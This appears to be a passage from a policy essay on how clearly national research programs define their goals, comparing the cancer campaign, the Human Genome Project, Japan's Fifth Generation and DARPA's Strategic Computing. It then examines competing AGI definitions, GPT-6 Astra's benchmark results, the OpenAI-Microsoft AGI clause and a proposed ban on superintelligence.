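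The Moonshot's target date is 2047, eighteen years after the latest date Biden could have left office. *The Biden Cancer Moonshot*, published by his outgoing White House in January 2025, listed activities such as a text-message service to help American Indians and Alaska Natives quit smoking, and a tobacco rule that would be the first of its kind in the world. Such measures could well save lives, but they are outputs rather than outcomes. Biden's successor then tried and failed to cut the NCI's budget. The target's survival depends on later presidents.

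In January 2026, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) reported the American Cancer Society's estimate of more than 2.1 million new cases that year. More men were being diagnosed with advanced prostate cancer, and breast cancer was becoming more common, especially among women under 50. Death rates from some cancers are falling faster than the Moonshot's target requires, and others more slowly. Among men, lung cancer mortality fell by 4.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2024, nearly twice the pace of the previous period, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. Colorectal cancer mortality fell by only 1.2 percent a year, less than half its earlier pace.

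### What brought the death rate down

The cancer death rate peaked about twenty years after the National Cancer Act. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, calculated that it fell 21 percent among men from 1990 to 2006 and 12 percent among women from 1991 to 2006. Because the rate had risen before those declines, in 2006 it was only 11 percent below its 1970 level for men and 6 percent below for women.

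To separate the effects of smoking, screening and treatment on cancer deaths, researchers estimate how many people would have died if one of them had not changed, and compare this with the number who did. The calculation is simplest for smoking. If smoking causes 30 percent of cancer deaths, halving the number of smokers will eventually prevent about 15 percent of cancer deaths, which was DeVita's figure.

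The effects of screening and treatment are hard to separate, because finding a tumor early helps only if doctors can treat it. Suppose that out of 100 deaths, screening alone would prevent 10 and better treatment alone would prevent 15, but the two together would prevent 30. The extra five deaths are prevented only by the combination, so a researcher who adds screening to a model before treatment will credit it with preventing 10 deaths, while one who adds it after treatment will credit it with 15. The NCI funds a group of modeling teams, called CISNET, to estimate such effects.

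Bailar's figures for 1991 to 1999 show how much the decline in smoking mattered. Among men, the fall in lung cancer deaths accounts for nearly half of the fall in all cancer deaths. Women had taken up smoking later, and their lung cancer deaths were still rising, which offset much of the fall in breast cancer deaths. As before, Bailar gave treatment little of the credit. The American Cancer Society's review also put tobacco control first, but it gave early detection and treatment together more credit than Bailar did.

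Byers's 1999 forecast projected that the existing decline in risk factors would produce a 21 percent fall, about four-fifths of the fall that occurred. If the forecast was right about those risk factors, everything else accounts for a fairly small share. This is only a rough check, because the forecast could have come close to the right total for the wrong reasons.

It is even harder to say how much of this was due to the national program. Smoking among men fell from 52 percent in 1965 to 35 percent in 1983, a decline that began before the Act. Cigarette prices nearly tripled between 1980 and 1991, which probably discouraged some smokers, but Greenwald attributed almost all of the increase to manufacturers and very little to taxes. Prostate cancer deaths also fell in countries that did little screening for the disease. The NCI most clearly deserves credit for better treatment and screening,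 because it paid for many of the trials behind them. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating its contribution as a percentage, because that would require knowing what companies, charities and other governments would have done without it.

### Which targets were useful, and to whom

| Target | Where the number came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NCI, 1985: halve the projected death rate by 2000 | A model of known measures, fully applied, with steady gains in treatment | About 3 percent lower in 1999 than in 1984 |
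| ACS, 1996: halve the 1990 rate by 2015 | A challenge from its board, which researchers modeled later | 26 percent lower |
| Von Eschenbach, 2003: end suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | Extrapolation from the growth of knowledge and technology | Missed |
| ACS, 2019: 40 percent below the 2015 rate by 2035 | College graduates' trend, applied to everyone | Due in 2035 |
| White House, 2022: halve the rate in 25 years | Recent scientific and medical progress | Due in 2047 |

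The NCI based its first target on a model, but missed it by more than the society missed its challenge. The NCI had calculated what was possible if nearly everyone did the right thing, and then adopted the result as its goal. The 1999 forecast worked better because Byers and his colleagues also considered what would happen if people didn't change their behavior.

But the NCI's model had one great advantage over the later pledge, because it broke the goal into objectives for smoking, screening and diet. By 1992, eight years before the deadline, the institute's advisers could see that the goal was out of reach and how far smoking and mammography were from their targets. Health officials and anti-smoking campaigners could use this to argue for more money, although they lost that argument in 1992. Von Eschenbach's board had no comparable objectives to check and could only ask him how he would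 measure success.

Von Eschenbach's pledge was useful mainly to people seeking attention and support for cancer research. He built the NCI's October 2003 budget request around it, ending with "We will not fail!" (von Eschenbach, 2003). That July, the American Association for Cancer Research gave him a sympathetic platform at the meeting where its officials thanked him for a $2 million subsidy, according to The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003). Yet the institute's inflation-adjusted budget peaked the following year, so the pledge also failed to keep funding growing, if that was its purpose.

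Cook-Deegan thought such promises damaged scientists' credibility, but conceded that the damage was hard to see. Despite the missed deadlines of 1976, 2000 and 2015, a president set another in 2022, and Congress continued to fund the NCI.

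## Three comparison programs: the Human Genome Project, Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Apollo's managers had a clear goal and a good idea of how to reach it, while the leaders of the cancer campaign had neither, so comparing the two programs can't show which difference mattered more. Three other programs help to separate the two factors. The Human Genome Project was a biology program, like the cancer campaign, but it had a measurable goal. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing program were national artificial intelligence efforts that combined a very broad ambition with some precise targets.

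### A biology project that could finish

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international effort to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in order. Congress heard that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. Many scientists doubted this, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which helped lead the American work. The project's leaders declared it complete on April 14, 2003, more than two years early and at a cost of $2.7 billion.

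The Human Genome Project had a numerical definition of completion. A "finished" sequence had to have fewer than one error in every 10,000 letters, with gaps only where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive* gives the goal as finishing 95 percent of the gene-containing parts of the genome. The researchers finished 99 percent. They also released their data freely, so other scientists could check it. In a 2004 quality assessment, more than 90 percent of the samples exceeded the accuracy standard, according to MDLinx's *On this day in medical history*.

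Managers could also measure progress. One of the intermediate goals in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals* was to sequence 500 million letters a year for less than 25 cents each. At that rate, three billion letters would take six years and cost less than $750 million. By November 2002 the laboratories were sequencing more than 1.4 billion letters a year for less than nine cents each, fast enough to sequence the whole genome in about two years. Nobody could make a similar calculation for a cure for cancer, because nobody knew how many steps it would take or what each would cost.

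Some of this precision came with experience. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, recalled that its members had not been sure that even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. The project's managers planned about five years at a time and revised their first plan in 1993 because the work was going faster than expected.

Even so, the completion date depended on the standard chosen, and could have been as early as 2000 or almost two decades behind schedule. In June 2000 the researchers had announced a draft that covered 90 percent of the gene-containing regions and had about 150,000 gaps. The 2003 version had fewer than 400 gaps but covered only about 92 percent of the whole genome, since the 99 percent figure applied to the gene-containing regions. It was "not completely complete, and perhaps never will be", according to Genome Biology's *Human genome project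 completed* (2003). The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gapless human sequence in 2022, without the Y chromosome, which followed a year later.

Stopping in 2003 was sensible. The missing regions seemed to contain very few genes, and NHGRI explained that closing the gaps would take new technologies and individual research projects. But the standard for completion made an exception for any DNA that the machines of the day could not read, so the project's leaders did not have to solve the hardest part of the problem. Kennedy's goal had no such exception, because it required NASA to bring the astronaut home safely as well as land him on the Moon.

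The project also finished before it delivered the medicine people hoped for. CBS News reported that researchers hoped to use the full code to find the faults that cause disease and, one day, correct them. On the day the project was completed, its leader, Francis Collins, described "the medical advances promised from the project" as still to come. Scientists had identified more than 1,400 disease genes by then, up from fewer than 100 in 1990, but identifying a gene does not cure the disease. The institute's next goals included finding the inherited causes of common diseases such as diabetes and sequencing a person's genome for less than $1,000. In late 2015 sequencing still cost just under $1,500. Collins conceded in 2010 that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

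The Human Genome Project shows that a large biology project can have a schedule and an end. But it had both a clear goal and a known route, so it can't show the effect of either one alone. When it began, scientists already knew how to read DNA but needed to do it far faster and more cheaply.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The name implied a leap beyond the four earlier generations of computers, which had begun with vacuum tubes and transistors. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* describes the project's goal as computers "closer to people" in how they communicated and handled knowledge, but no test could establish when a computer was close enough.

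The project also had a narrower technical aim, which was to build a machine with many processors working in parallel that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. Outsiders could measure inference speed, but it was at best a proxy for intelligence, because a very fast machine might still be unable to hold a conversation.

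According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the organizers of the Fifth Generation project divided the work into three stages instead of planning all ten years in advance. They planned each stage in detail at the end of the one before, with a budget that depended on what they had achieved. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers, which was roughly the size of the central institute in Tokyo. In the tenth year, companies had about 500 more people working under subcontract.

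The engineers built a parallel inference machine, an operating system for it and a programming language called KL1. The project's own account, *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, calls the machine the most powerful in the world for processing symbols rather than numbers. The project had achieved its objectives to some extent by March 1992, according to a summary circulated in June 1993 by Kahaner, an American who reported on Japanese computing.

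In June 1992, foreign computer scientists presented their evaluations of the Fifth Generation project at a workshop in Tokyo. One of them, Shapiro, wrote in *Report* (1992) that the event resembled "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials who attended. Speaker after speaker praised the project and urged the officials to keep its institute open. They especially admired the programming language and the operating system. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long term, and some called the heavy spending on it a mistake. They also agreed that the software had less influence than it might have had because it ran only on the project's own machines.

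Most of the speakers specialized in logic programming, the project's approach, so they had reason to want more of it. One reviewer, Tick, disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that he had held a grant to work at the institute for a year. Shapiro thought the speakers might have agreed because they were right, which is possible, especially as they criticized the hardware. But to judge whether the money had been well spent, officials also needed to hear from people outside the field. The ministry later funded a smaller follow-on project.

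Another reviewer, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, wrote in the *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure", since its economic impact was "probably close to zero". But he thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research, whose benefits might take many more years to appear. As a scientist, he praised the gains in speed from parallel computing and the use of logic to design both machines and software.

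Bibel also complained that the public had mistaken the project's vision for its final targets. The confusion was understandable, because the organizers had announced the vision in 1981 and it was much easier to grasp than the targets. So the engineers could build the machine they had planned and still disappoint people who expected a computer that understood them.

According to *Report on FGCS Project*, Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in the results, even though they had lent the project staff and worked as its subcontractors. The report predicted that the manufacturers would draw heavily on the engineers' skills once they wanted their own parallel machines. As in the cancer program, supporters could point to trained people and useful tools when the larger aim was out of reach.

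### Strategic Computing's two sets of goals

The Fifth Generation alarmed Americans. Roland and Shiman write in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that many in Congress found it more threatening than the Soviet Union. The fear was exaggerated, since America's lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade. But the fear helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, win new money for its own program. Strategic Computing ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion.

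DARPA commissioned the history by Roland and Shiman but withdrew its support before they finished. They interviewed many participants and saw internal documents, though not all they asked for. They had no obligation to flatter the agency, but a quarrel over access and funding may have made them less sympathetic to it.

The two officials who shaped the program wanted different things from it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to strengthen the whole field, from computer chips to AI software, and see what became possible. His version of the program aimed for "a broad base of machine intelligence technology". His superior, Robert Cooper, did not think Congress or the armed forces would pay for that, so he insisted on products and dates.

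Roland and Shiman compare this disagreement to a choice President Kennedy faced in 1961. His science adviser had suggested desalinating sea water, which could have helped people around the world, and Kennedy told him he was a great scientist but a lousy politician. Like Kennedy, Cooper chose goals that people outside the field could picture, and the October 1983 plan included one for each military service.

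| Goal | What DARPA wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | A broad base of technology | Not achieved, and no longer the main aim by the end of the 1980s |
| Army vehicle | Drive itself 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Canceled in 1988 |
| Air Force pilot's aid | Help a pilot with navigation, tactics and monitoring the aircraft | Some useful parts, but canceled before completion |
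| Navy battle management | Assess forces, suggest plans and explain them | Two systems that the Navy used |
| Speech recognition | Understand continuous speech from any speaker | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |

The targets for the vehicle were detailed. It would need about 6,500 decision rules and have to apply 7,000 rules a second. The best programs of the day had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Its vision system would need to run at least 250 times as fast as existing computers, on equipment that weighed no more than 500 pounds and used less than a kilowatt of power.

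These figures were precise, but the planners did not know how to reach them. A July 1983 draft of the plan said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The planners also wanted to develop the products alongside the technology that would make them possible. Engineers who had to show a working vehicle in 1985 could not wait for a breakthrough in 1988, so they used existing technology.

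### A vehicle that met its milestones

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle near Denver and had to demonstrate it on a fixed schedule. In November 1987 it reached its required top speed of 20 km/h on a road. It averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10, and steered around plastic trash cans. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. One panelist, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones soon afterward and canceled the vehicle the following April.

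Kanade complained that much of the company's effort went into finding existing techniques it could combine for the next demonstration. An early version of the software treated the ground as flat. The obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the engineers couldn't even test it in a parking lot. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left university researchers little time to try riskier ideas. These shortcuts helped the vehicle meet its next milestone but brought it little closer to driving across open country.

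Work toward a clear goal can therefore produce misleading signs of progress when nobody knows how to reach the goal. NASA's engineers could explain why a rendezvous in Earth orbit was a step toward landing on the moon, but nobody could say how much of the work on a faster road vehicle would apply to driving on rough ground.

The vehicle project had other problems too. The Army had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. The first phase cost only about $13 million, so lack of money may have played a part. But with slower tests and no fixed demonstrations, Carnegie Mellon made steady progress on its own vehicles, one of which later steered itself on highways for most of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. According to Roland and Shiman, none of the university's vehicles could do what DARPA had promised in 1983, though they were far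 better than anything that existed then.

The Navy's project went better, partly because it had a willing customer in the staff of the Pacific Fleet, who used early versions of a system that tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped to assign them. By 1987 the system could do in ninety minutes what usually took the staff fifteen hours. The result was clear and useful, but the task required much less understanding of the world than driving a vehicle across a field.

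### Why the program faded away

In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He believed that AI was possible in theory but that its researchers lacked the basic ideas. He compared trying to achieve it with existing methods to rowing to the moon, which would fail "no matter how many galley slaves you put on the galley". He cut the office's budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favored parallel computers, which were advancing quickly.

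Schwartz made the same argument that Nelson makes about fields with weak science, and he was largely right about the methods of the time. Programs built from hand-written rules worked in narrow areas but did not scale to harder problems. But a manager who supports only what is already advancing may also miss the idea the field needs. Carnegie Mellon later steered its vehicles with neural networks, which learn from examples and became the basis of modern AI. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted this approach. Schwartz did start a small program on it.

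By the end of the 1980s DARPA had shifted from machine intelligence to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for problems in science and engineering. Its managers drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing but never released it, and they gave Congress no formal account of what the first phase had achieved. The program ended on June 30, 1993, and Roland and Shiman say that only the accountants noticed. They argue that Congress should require a review after any program of this size.

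Changing direction was reasonable, given what researchers had learned. But machine intelligence had no test or defined endpoint, so DARPA could abandon the goal without anyone having to declare that the program had missed it. The agency had promised a vehicle, however, and had to cancel it.

Strategic Computing's defenders could also point to by-products. DART, a program that planned the transport of military supplies, supposedly did enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. DART was not among the original products, so this argument has the same weakness as the defense of the Virus Cancer Program. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the history, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if Strategic Computing had backed networks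 instead of AI.

Roland and Shiman conclude that a manager can plan a complex system such as the Apollo spacecraft if all the parts are "in hand or within reach", but that Strategic Computing's parts still had to be invented. Gwern's review, *ARPA and SCI*, likewise suggests that it may have been too early for many of the goals. This explanation fits the vehicle well but is less convincing as a general rule, because speech recognition also needed new methods and researchers did meet its goals.

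### The programs side by side

The next table applies the four questions about a national goal to each program, with separate rows for broad and specific goals. "Route" means what people knew when they set the goal.

| Program and goal | Condition? | Outsiders can test? | Date? | Known route? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: a working bomb | Yes | Yes | No | In principle | Met in 1945 |
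| Apollo: a man on the moon and back | Yes | Yes | End of the 1960s | In outline | Met in 1969 |
| National Cancer Act: advance the effort against cancer | No | No | No | Yes for the effort, no for a cure | Disputed |
| Virus Cancer Program: a vaccine | Yes | Yes | No | No | None by 1978 |
| Human Genome Project: a finished sequence | Yes | Yes | End of 2005 | Yes, but slow and expensive | Met in 2003 |
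| Fifth Generation: computers closer to people | No | No | About ten years | No | Not achieved |
| Fifth Generation: a fast inference machine | Yes | Yes | About ten years | In outline | Machine built |
| Strategic Computing: machine intelligence | No | No | About ten years | No | Not achieved |
| Strategic Computing: a self-driving scout vehicle | Yes | Yes | About ten years | No | Canceled in 1988 |
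| Strategic Computing: speech recognition | Yes | Yes | About ten years | Uncertain | Met |

The vaccine and vehicle rows are the most informative. Both programs had goals clear enough for outsiders to test, but failed because nobody knew how to reach them. A clear goal was evidently not enough. When people had at least an outline of how to reach the goal, they produced the bomb, the moon landing, the genome and the inference machine.

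No program in the table combined a vague goal with a well-understood way to reach the result people wanted. Such a program would best show whether vagueness does harm by itself. Childhood leukemia comes closest, because the NCI set no target for it even after doctors had learned to treat it well. Deaths from the main childhood cancers still fell sharply, so a vague national goal did not prevent progress where doctors knew what to do, although a target might have sped it up.

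Across these cases, whether a program achieved its goal seems to have depended more on knowledge than on how clearly the goal was defined. Clarity mattered more for whether anyone could tell if the program had succeeded, and whether its leaders had to admit failure.

### The trouble with choosing famous cases

Ten rows from seven programs are a very small and nonrandom sample. People still talk about the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. A crash program with a clear goal that failed early is much easier to forget, and so is a vague one that quietly did some good. If many programs with clear goals are missing because they failed, the table makes clear goals look more useful than they are.

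Hindsight also affects the answers. NASA's planners had judged a moon landing feasible before Kennedy chose it, but the AI programs are harder to classify. Roland and Shiman describe vision and rule-based expert systems as the two most promising technologies in Strategic Computing, yet these became its greatest disappointments, while speech recognition did well. An expert filling in the "known route" column in 1983 might have rated vision above speech. The column cannot help people choose a goal if they can fill it in correctly only after the results are in.

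The programs differed in other ways too. Apollo cost more than a thousand times as much as the first phase of DARPA's vehicle. Wartime urgency, competent managers and willing customers may explain some of the results. The three Strategic Computing goals are also not independent of one another, since the same agency set them and its budget troubles affected all three.

Strategic Computing's vehicle refutes the idea that a precise goal and a deadline guarantee a research program's success, and the Human Genome Project refutes the idea that biology cannot have either. But hand-picked examples cannot show how much a clearer goal improves a program's chances. Jung's study of 767 federal programs avoided much of this selection problem, but most of those programs were not trying to discover anything. A better test would start with every large research program in old federal budgets, whatever its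 outcome, and use only what experts wrote at the time to judge whether they knew how to reach its goal.

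## AGI as the goal of a national program

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, this was the top of the Commission's 32 recommendations. The Commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

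The two halves of this description set different standards. An AI that did everything about as well as an ordinary adult would satisfy the first half, but it would have to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best diplomats at diplomacy to satisfy the second. Outsiders could check its mathematics but would probably argue for years about whether it had surpassed the best diplomats.

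The Commission set no date for achieving AGI. The specific steps it wanted were multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Congress could provide all of these inputs without anyone building AGI, just as it nearly met the Panel of Consultants' spending target without anyone finding a cure for cancer.

The lack of a test for AGI is a bigger problem when the program is called a race. Kennedy chose the moon partly because everyone would see who got there first. If a Chinese company announced AGI next year, Congress could not use the Commission's description of AGI to tell whether the United States had lost.

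In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its goal is a computing platform for using AI in scientific research, not AGI, and the order gave the Energy Department 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for much more advanced AI, including AGI, which is a much smaller commitment than building it.

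NIST, the federal standards agency, has a web page titled *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 2026), where it describes its work as research, testing, standards and best practices. Like the "national effort" in the National Cancer Act, these are activities, and the agency could carry them out whether or not anyone built a superintelligent machine.

### What each definition would count as AGI

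OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

To apply this definition, someone has to decide what "most" refers to. Suppose desk work earns 60 percent of all wages, and an AI outperforms people at 70 percent of it but can't do physical work. The AI then outperforms people at 42 percent of all paid work, so it fails. If only desk work counts, it passes. Counting jobs or hours instead of wages could change the answer again.

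In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. The scale rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of nonphysical tasks they can handle. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and a "competent" one at least as good as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require matching the top 10 percent of skilled adults, matching the top 1 percent, and outperforming everyone.

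The scale proposed by Morris and colleagues compares an AI with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English would be compared with that of fluent speakers. By this standard, ChatGPT was already an "emerging" AGI in 2023, but no system was a "competent" one. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks a system would have to perform, so two people could use the scale and still put the same model at different levels.

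A later proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025), came closer to a test that outsiders could score. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory, each worth 10 percent of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent but got no credit for storing new long-term memories.

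Weighting the ten abilities equally is convenient, but nobody has shown that they matter equally. A model could also score 90 percent while completely lacking one ability, and a worker who remembered nothing from the day before would not be 90 percent as useful as a normal one. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying on the total alone for this reason. Their standard is also much lower than the Commission's, since a well-educated adult is far from the best in the world at most things.

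### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing by welcoming the reporters to "the AGI era" (Fried 2026, Axios). Within days Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

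Neither man named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang had made the same declaration earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips of the kind Nvidia sells. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, so it is worth checking against independent results.

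The most useful of these come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation uses to test AI. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to Buntz (2026) in the trade publication Research & Development World.

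Six months later Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard test setup and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and software condenses sessions that grow too long. The setup mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard setup and at least 96.7 percent in the other.

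There is a good case for each setup. The standard one treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But human players don't forget their reasoning between moves, so the second setup may be fairer for comparing a model with people. In that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, reported only the 99.9 percent score and said the settings better matched real use.

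If Congress had made human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3 a program's goal, it would have needed to specify the setup, just as a cancer survival target would have needed to specify which survival rate.

ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", did not claim that Astra had achieved it. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite solutions, unlike much of what people do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, accepted that Astra looked impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he denied that success on these games proved AGI and expected the model to struggle with open-ended work.

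The table compares Astra with the main definitions.

| Definition | What counts as passing | Did Astra pass in September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's | Beats the best people at every mental task | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| DeepMind's "emerging" AGI | At least matches unskilled people on a wide range of tasks | Yes |
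| DeepMind's "competent" AGI | At least matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks | Plausible, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Probably not |
| ARC Prize's | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown beyond the games |

OpenAI's own results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. These scores make it hard to believe that Astra beat the best people at everything, though they don't show how people would do on the same tests.

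OpenAI's GDPval test compares models with professionals on work from many occupations. It is the closest thing to a test of the charter's definition, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out. Brockman may still have been right, but the public had no way to check.

Under the Hendrycks definition of AGI, the main doubt about Astra is its memory. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, which helps it with long projects. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as compensation for missing long-term memory, so they would probably not give Astra a full memory score. An employer who cared only about getting the project finished might reasonably disagree.

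If Congress had funded the Commission's program in 2025, the program's managers could have cited Brockman's judgment in September 2026 to announce that they had finished, or equally cited the Commission's description to ask for many more years of money.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, the commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when it had arrived, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute between them.

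In 2023 they agreed on a financial test, according to documents that the news site The Information reported on and Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is more precise than the charter, but it measures how much money a system can make. A system that did one popular thing extremely well might earn that much, and a far more capable one might never qualify if competitors drove its price down. The test also depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned, so the companies could have argued over a forecast.

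In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Under the terms OpenAI published, it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. A panel can settle a dispute even when the definition is poor, because both sides agree in advance to accept its verdict. But this panel would still have needed some standard to apply, and in February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

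They apparently dropped the idea two months later. In matching statements on April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Neither company mentioned AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. This must be right for the revenue payments, since payments that don't depend on technical progress can't depend on AGI. It is a little less certain for the rest of the contract, which the companies have not published.

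Two companies with good lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on calendar dates. They may have had other reasons for the change, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But under the new terms, Brockman's remark in September had no obvious effect on the payments. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and he would have had reason to be more careful.

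### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faced the same problem in trying to ban the technology rather than build it. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of the most advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

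Under the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely test that ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from other evidence.

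The first part covers more systems than the name suggests. The sponsors' superintelligence only has to match people in many domains, while the Commission's AGI has to excel in all of them, even though "superintelligence" usually means something well beyond AGI. A prosecutor could argue that Astra already qualified because of its results in mathematics, cybersecurity and unfamiliar games, although it would fall short of the AGI that the Commission wanted the government to acquire.

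The sponsors' descriptions also differ. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", so an AI that only equaled people would be illegal according to the summary but not the press release. A court would go by the text of the bill, but companies and voters are more likely to read the descriptions.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can already automate such research, so Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but its reading follows from the sponsors' words.

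The sponsors draw the line early because, if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, a law that applied only after someone had built it would come too late. But companies still need to know where the line is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, a question a jury might have to decide in a criminal trial.

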